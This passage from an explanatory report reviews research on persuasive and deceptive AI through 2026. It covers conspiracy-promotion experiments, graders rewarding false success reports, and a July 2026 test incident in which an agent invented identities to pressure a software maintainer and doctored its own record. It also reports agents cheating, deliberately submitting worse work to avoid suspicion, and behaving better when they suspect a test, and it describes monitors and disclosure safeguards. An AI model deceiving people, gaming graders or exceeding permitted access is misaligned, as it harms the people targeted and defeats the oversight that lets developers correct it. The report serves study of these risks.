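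An accuracy rule can't do more than this because a persuader can mislead with true statements, as the lender's chatbot did by quoting only the monthly payments. Researchers call this paltering. For a conspiracy theory, it might mean listing real coincidences and leaving out the ordinary explanation for each. A fact-checker who goes through such a conversation line by line will find little to object to. In the quarter of GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion still raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

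One model in the fourth experiment behaved as if it already had an accuracy rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of them and refused in about 16%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to mislead, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same instructions 88% to 97% of the time.

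This behavior seems to depend on how a developer trains its model, which means a developer could also undo it. OpenAI's models haven't always behaved this way, since GPT-4o had complied almost every time. Greater ability doesn't automatically produce the behavior either, since the other three models were also among the most advanced of the time.

### What people would say in public

The fourth experiment also asked people, before and after the conversation, to write an imaginary social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they were to publish it. Here debunking had a much larger effect than promotion. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised the share who would publish a supporting post by less than nine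 points, which could be chance, and promotion by Gemini had no clear effect.

People's private beliefs had moved by similar amounts in both directions, so belief can't explain the gap. Debunking affected what people would share even when it hadn't changed their minds. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputations and take more care with a claim that might turn out to be false.

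If so, false beliefs that people pick up from an AI should spread to others less easily than corrections do. That would help contain misinformation on social media, provided real posts follow the same pattern as imaginary ones. But it wouldn't help someone who refuses a vaccine because of what a chatbot told them, since they can act on the belief without repeating it.

### More persuasive and less accurate

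In the 707-issue experiment, the settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate, even though the researchers told them to lie about politics only in one small test. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

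Training had similar effects. The post-training that made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive than its predecessor also reduced its share of accurate claims by about 13 percentage points. Open-weight models were 2.2 percentage points less accurate when a second model picked the most persuasive of their replies.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen with every setting chosen for maximum effect. Opinion would move by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4. The AI would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. True claims would roughly triple, from about 4.7 to 15.5 per conversation, while false ones would increase about sevenfold, from 0.9 to 6.6.

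Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims are mostly a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, having more false ones was not associated with greater persuasion. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of ones it knows well. Telling one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up also did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

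The conspiracy experiments suggest that whether the truth has an advantage depends on what the AI is arguing for. Most political positions have some good evidence supporting them, so a model can argue well for them without lying. A false conspiracy theory has much less, and the accuracy rule made the model's arguments for one noticeably weaker. Even then, lying more didn't reliably make a model more persuasive. Gemini made false claims about twice as often as Claude but raised belief by less.

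The trade-off isn't inevitable either. Training open-weight models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations raised their accuracy by about five percentage points without making them less persuasive. The danger is that a developer who rewards a model only for changing minds will unintentionally make its claims less accurate, and won't find out unless someone checks.

### What the listener already knows

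*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions, whose answers are either right or wrong. In February 2025, 1,242 Americans took part as quiz takers or persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, and others discussed each question by text chat with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The best quiz takers and the best human persuaders could win £10 on top of their £5 fee.

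| | Picked the answer a truthful persuader recommended | Picked the answer a deceptive persuader recommended | Accuracy with truthful persuader | Accuracy with deceptive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The truthful AI raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and the deceptive AI lowered it by 15.1. Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant difference between the sizes of these effects. The first two columns make truth look far stronger than deception because they don't account for how well people did alone.

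That comparison is a little unfair to the truthful AI, though, because only about 30% of answers were wrong to begin with, which left it less to improve. It corrected roughly 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while the deceptive AI spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. On this measure truth has an advantage, probably because many people who would have answered correctly actually knew the answer.

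The AI's lead over humans was also larger when it was deceiving people (10.3 percentage points) than when it was telling them the truth (3.5). Some of this is because truthful human persuaders did so well that they left little room for improvement. The human persuaders also had little incentive to work hard at deceiving people, since the bonus for the most successful was only £10.

Newer experiments support the idea that prior knowledge matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had AI and human advisers discuss science, logic and probability questions with people. When people were very unsure of their answer, AI advisers persuaded them of a false answer 82% of the time and a true one 76% of the time, a difference that could be chance. When people were about 90% confident, the AI succeeded 63% of the time with a false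 answer and 78% with a true one, a difference just short of statistical significance. Human advisers showed a much clearer gap, at 33% for false answers and 65% for true ones.

Humans were particularly bad at arguing for a false answer they had rejected, succeeding only 26% of the time. Perhaps they couldn't think of good reasons for it. An AI can argue fluently for either side, which may remove one of the ordinary protections against liars. But the experiment was too small to show that the truth matters less when an AI argues than when a person does.

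If the truth's advantage depends on what people already know, it will be weakest where they most need advice, because people tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know.

### Who gives the instructions?

A simple calculation shows how much the instructions matter. Suppose equally uncertain people discuss conspiracy theories with ordinary GPT-4o, in a mix of honest and misleading conversations. If the model may lie, the two kinds of conversation shift beliefs by almost the same amount in opposite directions, so beliefs become less accurate on average once just over half the conversations are misleading. With the accuracy rule, misleading conversations would have to outnumber honest ones by about 2.4 to 1 for that to happen.

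Companies that sell general-purpose assistants have little reason to promote false conspiracy theories to their customers, so a large majority of conversations are probably honest. If so, the average effect of persuasive AI on this kind of belief could easily be good, as the hopeful argument claims. But people who want to mislead can run an open-weight model on their own computer and leave out the accuracy rule. They can also choose their subject and audience, so we can't infer much from the average about the effect on the people they target.

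The owner of a popular assistant is in a stronger position, because a record of honesty makes a later lie more effective. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people discussed four questions with an AI and learned the correct answer after each. The AI then tried to talk them out of a correct answer they felt sure about. It succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right about all four questions and 21% if it had been wrong about all four. When people never learned the correct answers, an AI that had been wrong about all four succeeded 48% of the time, no less often than one that had been right.

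People can check some of what an assistant tells them, such as whether a recipe works or a program runs, but they can't check its account of a distant war or a new drug. An owner who wanted to deceive them about the war or the drug would have reason to keep the assistant truthful about everything else, so that people would trust it.

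## What happens when an AI system deceives people without being told to?

AI systems deceive people even when nobody has told them to, usually because it helps them finish a task. In July 2026, one system invented several people to pressure a stranger who maintained some public software. The stranger refused, and investigators found no harm. Researchers understand fairly well how training can produce this behaviour. It is much less clear whether it could lead to people losing control of an AI system, because that would take several steps that nobody has yet observed.

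### Errors, orders and means to an end

Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser) to repair a faulty program, and the agent falsely reports that the program now passes all its tests. The agent may have misread the results, which is an error. A manager may have told it to reassure the client whatever happened, which makes the lie the manager's. Or the agent may have failed to repair the program and claimed success because that was the easiest way to get its work accepted. The system itself adopted deception as a means to its task only in this last case.

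The client is equally misled in each case, but the remedies differ. More capable models make fewer errors, and a model can refuse an order to lie. If a model lies because it helps with the task, making the model more capable doesn't solve the problem and may just make the lie more convincing.

It is hard to tell from outside which of these has happened. In hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models often tried shortcuts that the rules didn't allow. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not reliably admit this when researchers asked, and described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut, so reading it didn't resolve the question either. As with the lender's chatbot, a better test is to remove the incentive and see whether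 the lie goes away.

### How training can teach it

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can only reward what it can check, so if a false report of success scores as well as a true one, training makes both more likely.

A grader that catches most of an AI system's lies can still train it to lie. Suppose a system that has failed a task can admit it and score zero, or claim success and score one point if the grader believes it. If the grader catches 70% of false claims and gives them zero, a false claim earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than admitting failure earns. Admitting failure scores better only if the penalty for each caught lie is more than about 0.43 points (0.3 ÷ 0.7). If the grader catches only 10%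 of lies, the penalty has to exceed nine points, and a penalty that large would do a lot of damage whenever the grader mistook an honest error for a lie.

A model might learn only a few bad habits from this, or it might learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to spot because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

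The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another version on documents implying the reverse. They then gave each version a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

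The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had implied that it rewards honesty. For the early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's belief about the grader therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. Before training on any of the documents, the late copy had broken its promise about as often as it did after training on the ones about finishing the task, so it was the belief that the grader rewards honesty that changed its behaviour.

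Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial points of programming style, which had no moral stakes. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, while its responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the model had simply become more responsive to whatever it had read.

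The 87% figure comes from unfinished copies of a model that is now old, so it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT breaks its promises. But it is good evidence of what training for results can do when nothing corrects it. It is uncertain whether safety training does correct it, because a model might learn only that graders reward honesty in situations that look like safety tests. The paper also cites a case Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

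### The July 2026 incident

Models usually deceive whoever set or graded their task, but in July 2026 a model deceived a member of the public. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, using seven models and two versions of the network. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, two from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

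In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent misleading messages and harmful files to real people, and one agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

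AISI tested the models under permissive conditions. To measure their full ability, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It did not specifically tell them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

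The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the runs. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. The agents had not broken out of their secure environment. A few of their actions had limited real-world effects, but AISI found no resulting harm. It also admits that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that watchful people stopped them where no technical barrier reliably would have.

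Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. This is a fair objection to some of the headlines, and AISI accepts that its own choices helped cause what happened. But AISI had asked the agents to break into a simulated network, not to lie to a stranger.

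### Did the model know that the people were real?

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, its lies were more like bluffing in a game than deceiving a stranger, though the maintainer had to deal with the same lies either way.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. They went back to the point just before the agent submitted its code and edited its summary of the work so far, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked every time,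 even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

The model's reasons for treating people as simulated were often poor. For example, it noticed that the project included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use them. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, though they knew too little about Anthropic's training to be sure. If they are right, a system can deceive people without writing down a plan to do so, because its reasoning contains an innocent excuse.

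The same team then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Two models did so in 7% or 8% of runs, and the remaining four in 1% or less.

Those four include Anthropic's more recent models, which may well be a sign of progress. However, these models were much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their conduct, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra's result, on the other hand, could make it look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might treat real people better than people it takes to be invented.

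### Cheating on tasks

Agents that break rules usually do so without contacting a stranger. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ greatly even between models from the same company.

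Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Some cheating is deceptive, because the user ends up believing that the agent did the job properly. An agent that deleted the file and said so would be cheating without deceiving anyone. Even deceptive cheating normally misleads only one user or a checking program. For an agent to deceive the public, the public's false belief would have to help it complete its task, and it would need a way to reach enough people. Most tasks meet neither condition. The 62.8% rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is therefore a good reason not to leave it alone with shared storage, but a poor guide to whether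 it would mislead voters. Similarly, the 0.8% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't prove that it would tell voters the truth.

The two are probably somewhat connected, though. Højmark and colleagues examined versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing the grader's supposed preferences shifted these versions' behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the ordinary model. Learning to cheat may therefore make a model more likely in general to put a grader's approval before other people's wishes.

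Developers can apparently do a lot to reduce cheating. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models didn't try consistently more or less often than weaker ones. It concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

Low rates are harder to trust if a model can tell that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In other tasks, Fable 5.2 said its solutions used different numbers from the ones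 in its code. Its account was so plausible that peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly marked these solutions as cheating.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that started with no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when a label showed that it had been rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% compared with 32%). Catching one agent may therefore come too late to stop others that have seen its work.

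### Persuading people instead of overpowering them

The catastrophic version of the worry, which Bostrom raised in 2014, is that an AI system could escape human control by talking people into helping it. A system that can't overpower the people who give it access, approve its work and leave it switched on might still persuade them. That would require all of the following:

| What would have to happen | Evidence by December 2026 |
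|---|---|
| The system pursues something its overseers would forbid | Good for breaking rules to finish a task or win a grader's approval, weak for seeking power |
| It needs help that only people can give | Good: Mythos 5 needed a maintainer's approval |
| It turns to persuasion or deception without being told to | Good: Mythos 5 did this in the same incident |
| It wins over the particular people who can help it | Indirect: AI out-argues experts among paid volunteers, but the maintainer refused |
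| Nobody notices in time | Partial: AISI took about three days to notice, but wary people outside AISI stopped the worst attempts |
| People can't reverse the result | None: AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert |

A system trying to finish a task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off first, even if it doesn't seek power for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a reward-seeking system might try to seize control of the grading. Both behaviors are plausible extensions of what researchers have seen, but the incident at AISI is not an example of either, since the agents left the institute's own systems alone.

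The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the people who control what an AI system can access. Experiments on persuasion measure how much volunteers change their views on questions where they have little at stake. An engineer in that role has more at stake, has colleagues to ask and may be expecting a trick. But engineers increasingly work with AI all day, and specialists mostly follow an agent's advice on technical choices. A system could make a routine request, such as for wider permissions to fix a fault more quickly, and nobody has tested how often the people responsible would agree.

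As in fraud, a single success might be enough. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of fooling someone, would have a 63% chance of working at least once. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a failure puts people on their guard. A scammer who fails can move on to a stranger who hasn't heard about it, whereas a system that needs help from one of a few engineers in the same office will soon run out of people who aren't suspicious. This helps the defenders, provided the people who see through an attempt tell their colleagues.

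### Narrow, found and stopped

People who expect the risk to be contained can argue that the incidents so far were narrow, and that somebody found and stopped them. The AISI case supports this quite well. It happened in conditions that ordinary customers don't get, and AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this and other recent incidents shared a lack of monitoring. Test organisers can fix this by monitoring their tests.

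But people can only count the incidents they have found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026. Staff found it only in August, after they noticed, while assembling material for outside reviewers, that some records had been overlooked.

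Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, which is considerable reassurance about break-ins during its own tests and training. However, the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it was poorly suited to finding a model that had misled the staff it worked with.

Some incidents lasted much longer than the one at AISI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a case in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. According to Scientific American, OpenAI researchers said the agents had shared material there for weeks. When the company deleted the board, the agents built a new one and kept collaborating. This was a break-in rather than a case of persuasion,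 but it shows that finding a problem doesn't always stop it.

More capable systems may also succeed where earlier ones failed. When Mythos 5 held back from an attack in the simulated challenges, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas the reasoning of most of the newer models was mainly about harm or the limits of the task. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a model held back by obstacles could attack more often where the obstacles are smaller. Greater skill would have the same effect. Across three successive OpenAI models, the share of runs with an attempted attack rose from 0% to 7% to 32%.

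Among Anthropic's models, though, the share fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to zero for the later Opus 5.5. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American in August that AI companies had "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of such behaviour and still couldn't. Anthropic's later results suggest that it has since made progress, unless its models have mainly become better at recognising tests.

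## Which safeguards exist, and how well do they work?

Existing safeguards work best against people who misuse a commercial chatbot, and much less well against people who run a model on their own computers. Few would stop the company behind a popular assistant from slanting its advice. Developers can test how manipulative a model is. EU law now also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but knowing this does little to make people harder to persuade. In a small experiment, warnings from a second AI made manipulation less than half as successful, but also made some people less likely to take good advice.

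### Testing a model before release

Developers get their first chance to prevent harm before they release a model. Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro is probably the most thorough published test of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in Britain) between a steady fund and a riskier one, while the model tried to steer them towards one of the two. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleep aid that could leave them groggy and a slower one with milder side effects. In the policy experiments, the model argued for or against a national policy. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same hidden goal, but its instructions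 didn't mention those tactics and banned deception and invented facts. The control group read one-sided information cards.

The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics made it dull and repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Indian participants' results differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will be harmless on every subject or in every country because it seems harmless in one.

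An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or got them to act. In finance, the manipulative version did significantly better on only one of four measures.

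The most likely reason is that both versions could make the same arguments, and most of the persuasion came from those arguments. Some tactics may also backfire. The model was less likely to persuade people in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to persuade them where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. But these are only correlations, and the team corrected them after finding an error in its data. A model might use fear and guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, in which case those tactics would be a result of the failure to persuade, not its cause.

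The count also depends on which tactics the judge looks for. The judge would flag the lender's chatbot from the earlier example if it invented a deadline, but not if it quoted only the monthly payments, because none of the eight tactics covers selective use of true facts. A developer who trained a model to do well on this count could end up with one that misleads people in less obvious ways.

Developers therefore need to measure the effect on people as well as count tactics, but experiments with thousands of participants are slow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, says that frequent releases require automated tests. Gausen argues that such tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies but can't show how well those arguments would work, because that depends on the listener. DeepMind has published the materials for its experiments so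 that others can repeat them. King's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) says the company plans to extend the experiments to audio, video and AI agents.

### What developers do with the results

A test protects people only if the developer acts on the results, and the two companies have taken different approaches. DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of tracked dangers in September 2025. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. Before releasing such a model widely, DeepMind would have to produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't say how large an effect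 would count as substantial.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy, but dropped it in April 2025. A danger now has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible path to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
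- Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, without advanced AI.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but didn't say which ones. The company said many of the problems need solutions across society. It said it would address the rest by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, telling its models not to manipulate political views, and investigating misuse.

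The severity criterion alone would exclude most of the harms people worry about. Even if AI doubled the $20.9 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, the harm would fall far short of OpenAI's definition. A stolen election might cause no deaths and no damage measurable in dollars. OpenAI's decision is therefore better evidence of how it defines severe harm than of how persuasive its models are.

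In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI no longer included persuasion in the framework even as a subject for further research. The old policy reserved its top rating for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which no model can do. But its second-highest rating was for a model roughly as persuasive as someone who can sway a whole country, and OpenAI had promised not to release such a model unless safeguards lowered the rating. Now that AI out-argues champion debaters, OpenAI would at least have had to explain under the old policy why its models didn't meet the second-highest rating. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

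By late 2026 the two companies' policies looked more alike on paper. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets three capability levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still working out how to assess manipulation and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It still bases its approach to the most serious risks on its *Preparedness Framework*, which leaves out persuasion. OpenAI has therefore published no level of persuasiveness that would delay a release.

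Monitoring can help because an influence operation needs accounts, targets and an organisation as well as a persuasive model, and a developer can sometimes spot these in how a customer uses its system. But the campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead even after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

DeepMind also relies on defences outside the company. It recommends only moderate security against theft for a model that crosses its manipulation threshold, partly because it considers "social defenses" viable. It gives no examples of these defences, but OpenAI's examples include marks that show where a picture or recording came from, and laws to promote such marks.

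### Getting an AI to admit what it is

Companies often give chatbots a human name and a job, which can leave customers unsure whether they are talking to a person. AISI's *RealityTest* (2026) tested whether AI systems would tell them. It first asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out. Only 31% of their replies asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Others included personal questions, such as "Are you married?", requests for a video call, and attempts to trip up the system by asking for a pancake recipe.

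The researchers then asked 17 text models and six speech models the direct questions while the models played roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did.

Six of the best performers then answered the same questions under different instructions. They told the truth in 75% to 91% of replies when they had no role to play, and in 52% to 78% when they had one. When the instructions included "Never say you are AI", they told the truth in 3% to 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role to under 5% with that instruction.

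Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, tested eight leading models and found that all of them hid their identity when the operator told them to. Seven claimed to be human even without that instruction when it helped with their task.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, treat honesty about being an AI as a behaviour of the model itself. This behaviour would carry over to every product that uses the model, whereas a website notice depends on each company to display it. For now, though, a one-sentence instruction from the operator usually overrides it. Developers could train models to ignore such instructions, but this would annoy people who want a companion or game character to stay in role.

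If a chatbot running a romance scam admits to being an AI, the victim learns the most important thing about their partner. However, people in dating scenarios were less likely to ask directly whether they were talking to an AI, presumably because the question might offend a real person. The admission helps much less when the AI is arguing about a policy. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that chatbots are just as persuasive when they say they are AI.

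### Labels and provenance marks

A label tells people that AI made something, and a provenance mark lets software check where it came from. The most widely backed system, C2PA, attaches a signed record to a picture or recording, listing the camera or program that made it and the edits made since. A watermark such as Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the picture, sound or text itself.

Either kind of mark can show that a file came from a particular AI tool, but a file without a mark may still be AI-generated. Taking a screenshot removes a C2PA record, thorough rewriting can remove a watermark from text, and someone with an open-weight model can leave the mark out. Marks also inform users only if platforms display the information. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying a C2PA record to eight social media services, and only YouTube told viewers that it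 wasn't real, in a note that was easy to miss.

Marks also can't show whether a message is true. A genuine photograph with a false caption can carry an accurate record of its origin, and an honest charity may use AI to draw its posters. Marks may therefore be more useful for defending real evidence. If a politician claims that AI made an embarrassing video, a signed record from the camera would be good evidence against that claim, provided the record was still attached when the video reached viewers.

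Labels don't seem to make AI text much less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the messages, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the source. The messages changed opinion by almost ten points on average. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels didn't significantly affect how much opinions changed. People apparently judged the argument more than its author, which is sensible if the argument is honest but doesn't protect them from false claims.

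Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found in experiments with almost 5,000 people that labelling a news headline as AI-generated made readers trust it less, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling it false. A law requiring labels on all AI-generated content would therefore reduce trust in honest publishers somewhat, without helping readers know which stories to doubt.

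### A second AI that watches the conversation

A defence can help the listener instead of changing the persuader. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people who each made four decisions, such as whom to hire, which fund to choose and how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, the AI they consulted had a hidden goal, such as selling a worse fund with a high broker's fee.

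Half of the participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden couldn't block messages or see the manipulative AI's reasoning, and it was a weaker model. The manipulative AI got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

The warden helped most with investments, where it cut the manipulator's success by 45 percentage points. It helped least with hiring, where the reduction was 19 points and could be due to chance. An honest adviser would also discuss the strengths of two candidates, so a warden has less to detect. The warden would probably have struggled with the honest but one-sided agent in Anthropic's experiment with the analysts.

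False alarms are the main drawback. When the AI adviser was honest, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision. This harm could outweigh the 35-point benefit in manipulative conversations, because most conversations are presumably honest. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations were manipulative, a warden would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. For the warden to do more good than harm, at least about one conversation in five would have to be manipulative, assuming both mistakes are equally bad.

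Wrongly distrusting an honest adviser often does less harm than trusting a dishonest one. When the warden deterred people from giving an honest coding assistant access to a folder, they usually sent it the specific files instead, which is arguably safer. Losing a pension to a fraudulent broker is far worse than choosing a slightly duller fund. A warden therefore makes most sense when someone is about to do something expensive or irreversible and has some reason to doubt their adviser, and it would be a nuisance in everyday chats about things like recipes.

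The experiment was small and the participants had no savings at stake. In 16,212 simulated conversations, with AI models in place of people, wardens cut manipulation from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even much weaker wardens reduced it by 21.2 percentage points on average. AI models are an unreliable guide to how people respond, but the result for weak wardens matters because a warden that needs little computing power could run on the listener's own device. A listener who relied on a warden from the same company as the assistant would have to trust that company for both.

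### Fake accounts

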